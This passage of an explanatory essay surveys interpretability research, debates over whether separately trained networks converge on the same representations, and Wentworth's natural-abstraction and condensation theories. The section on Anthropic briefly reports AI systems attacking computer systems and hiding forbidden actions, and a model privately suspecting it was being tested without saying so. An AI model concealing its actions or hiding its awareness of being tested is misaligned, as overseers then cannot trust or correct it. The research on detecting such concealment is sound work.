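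*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from a similar model. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent, so most of the activity at any moment matters little. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. With a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73 per cent of the reparable damage from switching the neuron off.

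Other researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to a newsroomamerica.com report (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross's project, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

Hilton and Cammarata are probably counting different things. A person can know what each word in a dictionary means without being able to follow a legal argument, and a label for every neuron similarly leaves out how millions of them work together. If a model had a million neurons and each label took 20 words, the full list would be more than 30 times as long as *War and Peace*, but about 1/500 the size of the weights of a model like Qwen3-32B. If descriptions that short captured most of what the neurons do, the network would be far from irreducible,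 even though nobody could remember the whole explanation.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how those components interact. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, but does not claim that it is impossible.

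Much of the case for the change is about urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more of what it does. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey wants interpretability to help investigators find out why. A team could reasonably make this choice even if it expected somebody to find a complete theory in 20 years. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly.

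Anthropic has had more success translating activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

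These descriptions are short partly because the copy that rebuilds the activation is a full language model, which already contains most of what the words refer to. They also cover what is in the model's activations at a given moment, while a theory of the network would have to explain how that content got there. The descriptions are useful for catching a model that conceals something, but they add little to the case that its mechanisms have a compact explanation.

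### The complex-systems objection

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that a complete account was never a realistic aim. They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through weak connections. Scientists do not predict the weather by following every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. People often can't explain their own choices either. Dozens of small things may influence a driver to pick one parking space over the next, and the driver may be unable to name any of them.

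Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might have to fit into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contained a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

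This is a good argument against a paragraph-long explanation. But an explanation could be far too long for anyone to memorise and still be a tiny fraction of the length of the network, since a terabyte is a billion times longer than a kilobyte. Engineers work with aircraft whose manuals no single person knows by heart. An explanation also doesn't have to be detailed enough to build a replacement.

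Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is harder to answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to deal with situations that no simple rule covers, and that these are often the dangerous ones. Even Gross's tiny networks have such cases. They copy numbers below about 7 unreliably, which doesn't matter when a larger number is present but can cause mistakes in the one input in 7,000 that contains only small ones. The explanation "find the largest number and copy it" omits this flaw and is still almost perfectly accurate on average. Likewise, an average loss increase of 2.9 per cent doesn't show whether the increase is spread evenly over everything a model writes or concentrated in the few situations that matter most for safety.

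Their other evidence is the field's record. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the highlights barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. At DeepMind, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Researchers studying the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla took months to find the neurons involved in a single task, and those neurons explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should study higher-level patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study storms. If such patterns exist, a compact theory might be written in terms of them, so the complex-systems argument mainly counts against explanations that start from individual neurons.

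### What would count as a lower bound?

Repeated failure to find a short explanation is a good reason to spend less money on a method, but it is weak evidence of how short the best explanation is. Any explanation that somebody finds sets an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. Sceptics who believe that a network is irreducibly complex need a lower bound, which means ruling out every shorter explanation, including those nobody has thought of.

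Logic makes it very difficult to prove that a network has no short exact description. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent formal system has a fixed limit above which it cannot prove that a particular object's Kolmogorov complexity lies. With ordinary axioms, that limit is far below the size of a modern network. If a proof above the limit existed, a short program could search for it and output the object, and that program would itself be a short description of the object. Legg's limit on proofs about predictors holds for the same reason.

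Some networks have short, exact descriptions that explain nothing. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its training program and a record of the random numbers it started from would in principle be enough to reproduce its weights. But a chess player who wanted to know why AlphaZero gave up a bishop would learn nothing from them. A useful minimum length for explanations would therefore have to apply to those that people can use without repeating the training.

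A telephone directory of a million seven-digit numbers assigned at random contains about 23 million bits, or 3 megabytes, of information, and a shorter description would almost certainly get some of the numbers wrong. Language models also store many names, dates and spellings that are nearly as arbitrary, so part of their contents must be incompressible. This sets a minimum length for a description of the facts a model has memorised, but neither the proofs nor the autoencoders establish a minimum for a description of how it reasons with those facts.

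## Do separately trained networks converge on the same representations?

Most of the evidence so far comes from analyzing individual networks. Comparing networks is another way to test whether what they learn is mostly an accident of training. If it were, two networks that started from different random weights would learn different things. Anything they have in common must come from causes they share, and there are few of those beyond the data, the task, the architecture and the learning rule. Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features, circuits or representations.

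Simon and colleagues list universal behaviour as one of five signs that a theory of deep learning is emerging, and compare it with critical phenomena in physics. A fluid at the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable follows the same mathematical laws as certain magnets about to lose their magnetism, because almost none of the molecular detail matters there. Optimists hope that most of the detail in a trained network won't matter either.

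### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the most ambitious version of this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, purpose and type of data. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same objects, so networks trained on either might learn similar representations of those objects.

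In this debate, a representation is the list of activations that a network produces for an input. The activations are the input's coordinates in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs lie close together in each space. They don't compare the coordinates one by one, because the fifth activation in one network may have nothing to do with the fifth in another. To compare a vision network with a language model, they use captioned photographs and check whether photographs that are close in one space have captions that are close in the other.

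Suppose two networks each place six words on a line:

| | apple | pear | bus | truck | spaniel | poodle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so a score based on nearest neighbours is a perfect 1. But fruit is closer to vehicles than to dogs in network A, and the reverse is true in network B. Global measures penalise this difference because they use all the distances or similarities. A popular one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), calculates the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network, then measures how well the two tables of similarities match, ignoring overall scale.

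Huh and colleagues mainly measured similarity as the fraction of an input's ten nearest neighbours that were the same in both networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had representations more similar to one another than the weak networks did. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision networks more closely. Other researchers had already joined the early layers of one vision network to the late layers of another, with only a simple learned connection between them, and the combined network still worked.

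However, the scores between language and vision reached only 0.16, which means that a photograph and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01 with the 1,024 pairs in the sample. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

### Does the agreement survive correction?

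*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that bigger networks can look more alike by chance. Global similarity scores for two unrelated representations rise with the number of dimensions, unless the number of inputs rises too. Deeper networks also have more chances to match, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that score is picked from 768 comparisons.

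To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that photographs no longer had their own, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles reveal what scores chance alone produces. They then rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (real score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

The threshold is a score that chance exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time, and a negative result counts as zero.

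They applied the correction to 204 pairings of a vision network with a language model. Before it, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the capability of the language model, and afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. More capable models increasingly matched vision networks in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods and not on a whole geometry. (A correlation of 0.45 is a good deal less than 0.86, but it isn't zero.)

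Even the agreement about neighbours may extend only to broad categories. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 pairs are too few to test it. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle simply because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It held steady when they counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items. They concluded that image and text networks share broad categories but arrange the members of each differently.

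*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that Gröger's comparison had mixed up two distinctions. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two distinctions, the paper used a global measure that ignores distances, which compares the shortest set of links joining all the inputs in each network. In the example above, network A's shortest set joins apple to pear, pear to bus, bus to truck, truck to spaniel and spaniel to poodle. Network B's set has three of the same five links, so the score is 0.6.

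On the same 204 pairings, this global score survived the correction and generally rose with network size, as the neighbour score did. You and colleagues then gave less credit to links whose lengths differed between the two networks. At their mildest setting, a link whose length differed by 10 per cent earned 91 per cent of full credit, and the average scores fell by about a sixth. At a stricter setting, such a link earned 39 per cent, and the scores fell by almost two-thirds. A stricter standard is bound to lower the scores, but it also flattened their rise with network size. You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

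In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) raised problems for all these interpretations. The new global measure mostly repeats the local one, because the shortest set of links always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. All three links that the two toy networks share are of this kind, although the networks arrange the groups differently. In real pairs of vision and language networks, about 88 per cent of the shared links were also nearest-neighbour links. The other links matched more often than chance would predict, but this matching has not been shown to increase in larger models.

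Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger's correction can itself remove a global trend. Suppose a small model has a real score of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.2, while a larger one has a real score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. The corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so a rising trend has become a falling one. This can happen because the threshold tends to follow whichever layers match best by chance, and they need not be the layers where the real match is best. The effect on CKA differed between four families of language models:

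| Family of language models | Trend of CKA with size, before | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. This undermines the evidence against global convergence but doesn't provide much evidence for it. Two of the families have only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. The results also depend on seemingly minor choices, which makes them a poor basis for conclusions about the nature of reality. When the team left out a routine step that trims extreme activations, the trends in BLOOMZ's middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score.

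Commenting on Koepke's result, Shi and colleagues pointed out that an input's ten nearest neighbours cover a smaller region as the collection grows, so the score tests agreement at a finer scale. How fast the score falls indicates how fine-grained the agreement is. With each doubling of the collection, the typical score fell by about a third for a vision network paired with a language model, by about 14 per cent for two vision networks, and by less than 1 per cent for two copies of one language model that started from different random weights. Networks with the same design and data therefore agree in fine detail, at least about which inputs are neighbours.

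Koepke and colleagues had found that the match between language models and vision models stopped improving with newer language models. The most recent paper, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026), traces this largely to poor captions, which restores part of the original claim. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its match with vision models was 0.46. With careful, detailed captions it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after another model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematics had no significant correlation with the match, so the convergence seems to concern knowledge of the visible world more than reasoning.

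Herbst and colleagues also report that, with good captions, vision and language networks shared just over three of their ten nearest neighbours, more than the two halves of CLIP did, even though CLIP was trained to match images with text. Two networks of the same type shared about five. Networks therefore seem to converge on coarse categories, but nobody has shown that networks trained on different kinds of data share a full geometry or are moving towards one.

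### Different circuits for the same sum

Two networks can arrive at similar representations by different calculations, so researchers have also compared circuits. The small network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds two numbers by a method called the Clock, which is like turning a dial by one number and then by the other. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that small changes in the training settings or the starting weights could produce a different method, which they named the Pizza.

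The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the dial. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, which is half their sum. The midpoint between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1, and doubling that gives 2, the correct answer on a clock. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the dial and has no direction. Networks that use it need several dials with different steps, so that one dial can handle pairs that another can't.

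The 2025 paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that these methods are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Each neuron in the networks responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several such sets together identify the answer.

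So the networks differ neuron by neuron but agree at a more abstract level. This kind of agreement is easy to overstate, since at a sufficiently abstract level all of them just add. The unified account is more informative because it also predicts how many features a network needs, which grows only logarithmically with the size of the clock.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda found a similar mixture in 2023 in small networks that learn group operations, such as combining two shuffles of five cards into one. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle as a matrix in a limited number of basic ways, and the networks used matrices of these kinds. Which kinds a network used, and the order in which it learned them, varied from one random start to the next. Although these networks do not fully converge, they still have a compact theory, because one short account covers them all and a few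 extra words specify any particular network.

Some differences between networks don't affect what they compute. If the last step of a network multiplies its activations by a matrix, that matrix can undo any reversible stretching or rotation of the activations. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple linear networks to reproduce their inputs, each from its own random start. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size met their standard for matching neighbours, distances or CKA, and more data didn't help. When they added a penalty on large weights, the pairs matched reliably with about 4,000 or more examples. In more realistic image networks, the penalty again produced close agreement, but several of the team's other predictions failed.

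Sparse autoencoders also vary between runs, although people have hoped that the features they find would be a network's real working parts. Shi and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained from different random seeds share only some of their features. When both autoencoders are trained on the same network, the network can't explain the difference, so at least some of the features must depend on the autoencoder.

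Later work by Gerasimov and colleagues makes this less discouraging, because the features that rarely reappear tend to lie in small regions of the activation space that do reappear. Different networks may divide the same region into different features. If so, a theory of network contents should describe these regions rather than individual features, and current explanations, which label features one at a time, would be partly arbitrary.

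### Agreement is not brevity

Even if these disputes were all settled in favour of universality, and every capable network turned out to have the same contents, those contents might have no short description. Two accurate encyclopaedias agree about the lengths of thousands of rivers because both describe the same rivers, but no brief principle generates the list. Similarly, if ten thousand separate heuristics help to predict text, such as one for spelling plurals and another for matching cities to countries, then every network that predicts text well will have most of them. Researchers comparing these networks would find close agreement, even if no short principle generates the heuristics they share.

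Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence, but most of them don't imply that the shared representation is compact. Fewer representations can serve a thousand tasks than can serve ten, so broad training leaves networks less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. Huh and colleagues also suggest that networks favour simple solutions, and increasingly so as they get bigger. This is more relevant to a compact theory, but the simplest solution that fits a large part of the internet could still be enormous.

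*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the networks and their capacity are unlikely to explain all the agreement, because a representation depends on the input as well as the network. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are supposed to be converging to.

Huh and colleagues do offer one precise candidate. They consider an idealised world in which every kind of observation preserves all the information about events, and networks that learn by telling whether two observations occurred close together in time. Such networks end up with

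similarity of a and b = log [ P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)) ] + constant

Things that occur together more often than chance would predict are therefore close in the representation, whether the network learned from pictures or text. Huh and colleagues tested this on colours. Networks that learned which colour words occur together in text arranged the colours roughly as people perceive them, and so did a calculation based on which colours occur together in photographs.

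The formula is compact, but it can't describe colours, or anything else, until somebody supplies the probabilities. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs. Regularities in the language would greatly compress a table of their probabilities, but sceptics and optimists disagree about how far. Huh and colleagues suggest that the shared representation might be relatively simple if the fundamental laws of nature are. But photographs and sentences are mostly about particular things, which are more like Kosoy's coastline of Africa than the laws of physics.

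In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a small case in which the causes of convergence are known exactly. They invented pairs of languages with random grammars. Each sentence grows from a single hidden symbol, which expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, until there are 16 words. Each level has 64 rules, four possible expansions for each of 16 symbols. The two languages share the upper rules and differ in the lower ones, much as a sentence and its translation share a meaning but use different words.

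The best way to predict the next word is belief propagation, which works upwards from the words seen so far to estimate the hidden symbols, then downwards from those symbols to the next word. Its representations of a sentence and of that sentence's translation should therefore be most alike halfway through, when it has reached the symbols the two languages share. Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in transformers they had trained on these languages, even when each transformer had seen only one of the two. Real language models also represent translations most similarly in their middle layers.

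These networks converge on a short procedure and a list of rules. The procedure would fit on a page for any language, but the list can be any length, and nobody can compress it much because the rules are random. If a grammar had a thousand times as many rules, large enough networks trained on enough data would presumably converge just as closely on a list a thousand times as long. Measures of similarity can't distinguish the two cases.

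Herbst and colleagues report that nearly all the agreement between vision and language networks fits into about 100 dimensions, while the language models' own spaces have between 1,536 and 5,120. This looks more like evidence of compactness, but a space with few dimensions can hold a great deal of detail. A map of the world has only two dimensions, yet a list of the positions of a million towns on it would still be very long.

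Convergence is also weaker evidence about reality than the reference to Plato implies. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers tend to use similar designs and hardware and often want systems that resemble people, which could make networks alike for reasons that have little to do with the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that the measurements support a more modest claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. It uses an old problem from the philosophy of mind. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs, and also to horses in poor light, the correlation doesn't show whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or correctly represents anything that is either a dog or a dimly lit horse. Two networks with the same state would get a perfect similarity score either way. To tell which it represents,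 researchers would have to find out how the rest of the network uses the state.

Universality could still make a theory of network contents more worthwhile, even if the theory were long. An anatomy textbook runs to more than a thousand pages, but the length is worthwhile because one book covers nearly everybody. If networks shared most of their contents, researchers could likewise write one long explanation and then list only the corrections for each new network. The similarity scores don't measure how long the explanation or the list would be. To find out, researchers would have to write an explanation for one network and count the corrections the next one needs.

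## Does the world contain concepts that any mind would learn?

Networks may come to represent the same things because engineers build and train them alike. They may also do so because some concepts predict the world so much better than the alternatives that almost any capable mind would learn them. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has spent several years trying to make this second idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, precise. If the hypothesis is right, the world explains much of what minds contain, and the details of each mind matter less.

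An abstraction is a summary that keeps the information useful for prediction and discards the rest. According to the hypothesis, the world can be summarized with far less information than it contains, a wide range of minds converge on the same summaries, and these include everyday human concepts such as trees and windows.

*Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023), a detailed review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It can ignore the position of each hair, because noise swamps any effect of a single hair long before it reaches the mouse. A dog chasing the same cat needs the same two facts, even though its goal is different.

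Nate Soares of MIRI, who had worked on a similar idea, used a box of gas to illustrate why any mind might need the same concept. A being with near-perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and enough computing power could predict the velocity of one particular molecule a long time from now. Anyone else can do no better than a standard probability distribution that depends only on the average energy per molecule. Even a superhuman mind that lacked either the knowledge or the computing power would therefore have to use energy or something equivalent, just as people do. The hope is that "tree" and "window" resemble energy in this respect.

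Jenner and colleagues also require natural abstractions to be roughly discrete. A mind could keep track of a gear's speed of rotation and its temperature, but it could instead track three times the speed plus twice the temperature, or any of infinitely many other mixtures. Two minds will have recognisably the same concepts only if something leads both of them to speed and temperature.

### When can one mind translate another's concepts?

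Two models can predict the same observations and still have very different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions that guarantee a translation between such models. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on how likely every combination of observations is. Each agent also has a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps explain the observations. Alice's might be temperature, and Bob's might be a quantity she doesn't know.

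A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if it accounts for everything they have in common. Once an agent knows Λ, learning X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a loaded die, for example, mediates between two sets of rolls. Seeing many sixes in the first set might lead someone who doesn't know the bias to expect more in the second, but it gives someone who already knows the bias no reason to change their expectations.

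A variable Λ′ is redundant if either part of the world is enough to determine it:

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a picture of it, since any one patch reveals the colour.

A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant. Temperature is an approximate example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, two well-separated chunks give almost the same temperature reading, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because the molecules move chaotically and, once the temperature is known, the exact state of one chunk doesn't help predict the exact state of the other.

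The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose that Λ is a mediator, that Λ′ is a redundant variable that is either red or blue, and that the two colours are equally likely given Λ. The observations X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so there is a 25 per cent chance that X₁ indicates red while X₂ indicates blue. But Λ′ is redundant, so X₁ and X₂ always indicate the same colour and the chance of a mismatch must be zero. The same contradiction arises unless Λ makes one colour certain, so Λ must determine the colour.

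Suppose Alice's concept is a natural latent and Bob's is any latent variable that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ (a mediator). The theorem implies that Bob's concept determines Alice's, because hers is redundant. If Alice's concept is temperature, Bob's contains enough information to work out the temperature, though it may contain much else. If both concepts are natural latents, each determines the other, so they are equivalent.

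Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of concept carries this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. It counts as a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ by hearing X₁ again. He could also use X₂. To be sure of a translation in both cases, Alice needs a concept that follows from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

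Real concepts meet these conditions only roughly, so the theorem includes error terms. They are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip:

uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ ≤ ε(mediation) + 2 × ε(redundancy)

Wentworth and Lorell calculate these errors for Carol, who flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes the median, the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once she knows it. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually have the same median.

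They may differ if the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first median only when the probability of heads is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That has a 6 per cent chance of being so, and the doubt then amounts to about one bit, which makes an average of 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. Someone who knows the bias is therefore uncertain about the median by at most

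0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

The median is not itself a natural latent. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time has the same median as one that lands heads 95 per cent of the time, so Carol can still learn about the second batch from the first after she knows the median. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent, because the two batches are independent given the bias and either batch gives a good estimate of it.

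### What the theorem leaves open

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if an observer could work out the same quantity from either observation alone, and the observations have nothing else in common. The heights of a father and son are related, for example, but neither height is enough to work out the genes and upbringing that connect them.

Alice and Bob also have to divide the world in the same way. If they treat 1,000 rolls of a die as separate observations, a single roll gives almost no information about the bias, so the bias isn't redundant in the strict sense. If they treat the rolls as two batches of 500, the bias is nearly redundant, because either batch gives a good estimate of it. Even temperature depends on how the system is divided, since a chunk of three molecules hardly has a temperature.

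Jenner and colleagues had already raised this problem with earlier versions of the theory in 2023. Suppose that two particles are always on the same side of a line, both to the left or both to the right. The side can be determined from either particle's position, so it is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The side can't be determined from the distance, so it is no longer redundant, even though the particles haven't changed.

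Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred way to divide up the world because influences travel locally, so it makes little sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant places. One reviewer was not convinced, since it seems reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it. Locality is a good guide to dividing up gases and gears, but it's less clear how to divide up an economy or a friendship.

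A translation can also exist but take too long to compute to be useful. Suppose Bob stores the temperature in encrypted form. The encrypted value determines the real one, so under the theorem Bob has Alice's concept, even though Alice might need billions of years to extract it. Wentworth agreed with this criticism and said he was working on it. The 2025 theorem still covers only whether the information is present, not how much computation it takes to extract.

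The theorem doesn't establish how many natural latents the world contains, which is the most important gap for a compact theory of intelligence. Jenner and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that no theorem showed that many minds converge on the same abstractions, or that natural abstractions are discrete or small. Wentworth had once called a claim about their small size "basically proven", and he conceded that he had been overexcited. The 2025 paper gives reasons to expect convergence but doesn't prove it. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates, which suits a mind with limited capacity, and also the largest that is redundant, which suits a mind that can't rely on any single input.

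Soares made two complaints about the earlier mathematics. The first was that a key theorem held only for infinitely many variables, so it could not help explain a concept like "window", since there are finitely many windows. The new theorem largely fixes this, because it works with just two observations and accounts for errors. The second complaint was that the mathematics assumed simple summaries exist, when it should have explained why the world has so many of them. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap. It remains one, because the new theorem describes what follows if a natural latent exists but gives little idea of where to find one.

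Soares guessed that a standard loose enough to count "window" as a natural abstraction would also count an enormous number of other concepts, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which of them it used. If so, capable minds might be able to learn one another's concepts but ordinarily think in very different ones.

Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, but he and his collaborators have tested it very little. Jenner and colleagues found this worrying because he had announced a plan to test it almost two years earlier. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers. Wentworth and Lorell now cite measured similarities between neural networks as evidence, but these are much stronger evidence that networks agree on broad categories than that they agree on details.

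It is also unclear what evidence would refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns "most" minds, or a "wide variety" of them, so a defender can dismiss any two systems that fail to converge as exceptions. One critic complained that defenders readily agree that many systems use different abstractions, but then treat this as irrelevant to the hypothesis.

### Is there a formula for good concepts?

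Some critics think the approach is too simple for its subject. One of them, commenting on Wentworth's 2025 research plan, wrote that asking for the formula for good concepts should sound like asking for the formula for useful technologies, or for a strong economy. Many separate ideas go into an economy, and probably into a mind's ability to form concepts. The critic estimated that people had already made at least 10,000 contributions to the understanding of concepts, each as valuable as natural latents, and that most of the work was still to come.

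The analogy is a little unfair, because Wentworth and Lorell offer a test that a concept can pass or fail, not instructions for inventing concepts. A short test can apply to a very long list of things. Engineers, for example, have a short law that rules out perpetual motion, even though they have no formula for useful machines. The critic's point is stronger against the idea that such a theory is nearly complete.

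The theory might miss a lot, including numbers. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on the floor, no one could tell from any single object that there are three. The number three is therefore not redundant across the objects, although it must be one of the most widely useful concepts. Jenner and colleagues likewise note that the theory was built for physical abstractions such as trees, and that many concepts that matter to AI researchers, such as agency and modularity, seem more like mathematical ones.

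Another commenter accepted that natural abstractions exist but made an exception for concepts that depend on a mind's architecture, such as love and humour, which may come much more naturally to humans than to an AI. But a concept of love would be useful to any system that has to predict what people do, whether or not it can feel love. This only partly answers the commenter's worry. A system could learn to predict what people find funny today, but what they would find funny after a century of new experiences may depend on how human brains work, and a system built differently might extend the concept differently.

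Kosoy, whose argument from Occam's razor favoured a simple theory of minds, thought that the research should draw more on learning theory. To show that all minds learn the same abstractions, researchers need to work out which ones a mind can learn from a realistic amount of data and computing power. A concept could pass the tests of mediation and redundancy and still be too hard for any mind to find.

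### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has similar aims but deals with a whole system of concepts at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of them. Storage is unlimited, and the clerk can follow any instructions, however laborious. The aim is to minimise how much text the clerk has to fetch.

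Suppose that a full answer about fluid mechanics takes 50 pages and one about population dynamics takes 45, and that both include the same 20 pages on differential equations. The desk could arrange the material in several ways:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for fluid mechanics | For population dynamics | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| One notebook per subject | 50 | 45 | 95 |
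| A separate notebook for the shared pages | 50 | 45 | 75 |

Giving the shared pages their own notebook is best for every visitor. Ordinary compression measures only total length, so by that standard this arrangement is no better than a single unreadable notebook of 75 pages. Under condensation, an arrangement scores better if it separates the material into reusable parts, which are the theory's version of concepts. An arrangement is a perfect condensation if it reaches the theoretical minimum for every set of questions.

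Eisenstat proved that if two agents both condense the same data almost perfectly, their concepts must approximately correspond. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, summarises this as the claim that there is a right answer to what the concepts in a set of data are. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, state the exact version. In a perfect condensation, any concept in one agent's system and all the more general concepts above it are together determined by the same level of the other agent's system, and vice versa. They also prove that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

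Gillen and Chiang test the idea on 36 points that form four clusters, with the clusters arranged in two groups. Two models can describe the full dataset equally well. The first predicts each point from all the earlier ones. It scores badly on most small sets of points, because accounting for the last few points requires all the others. The second has a centre for each cluster, a centre for each group and a shape that all the clusters share. It scores much better, and it uses the concepts that a person would probably use. Its score still isn't perfect, because a single point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre.

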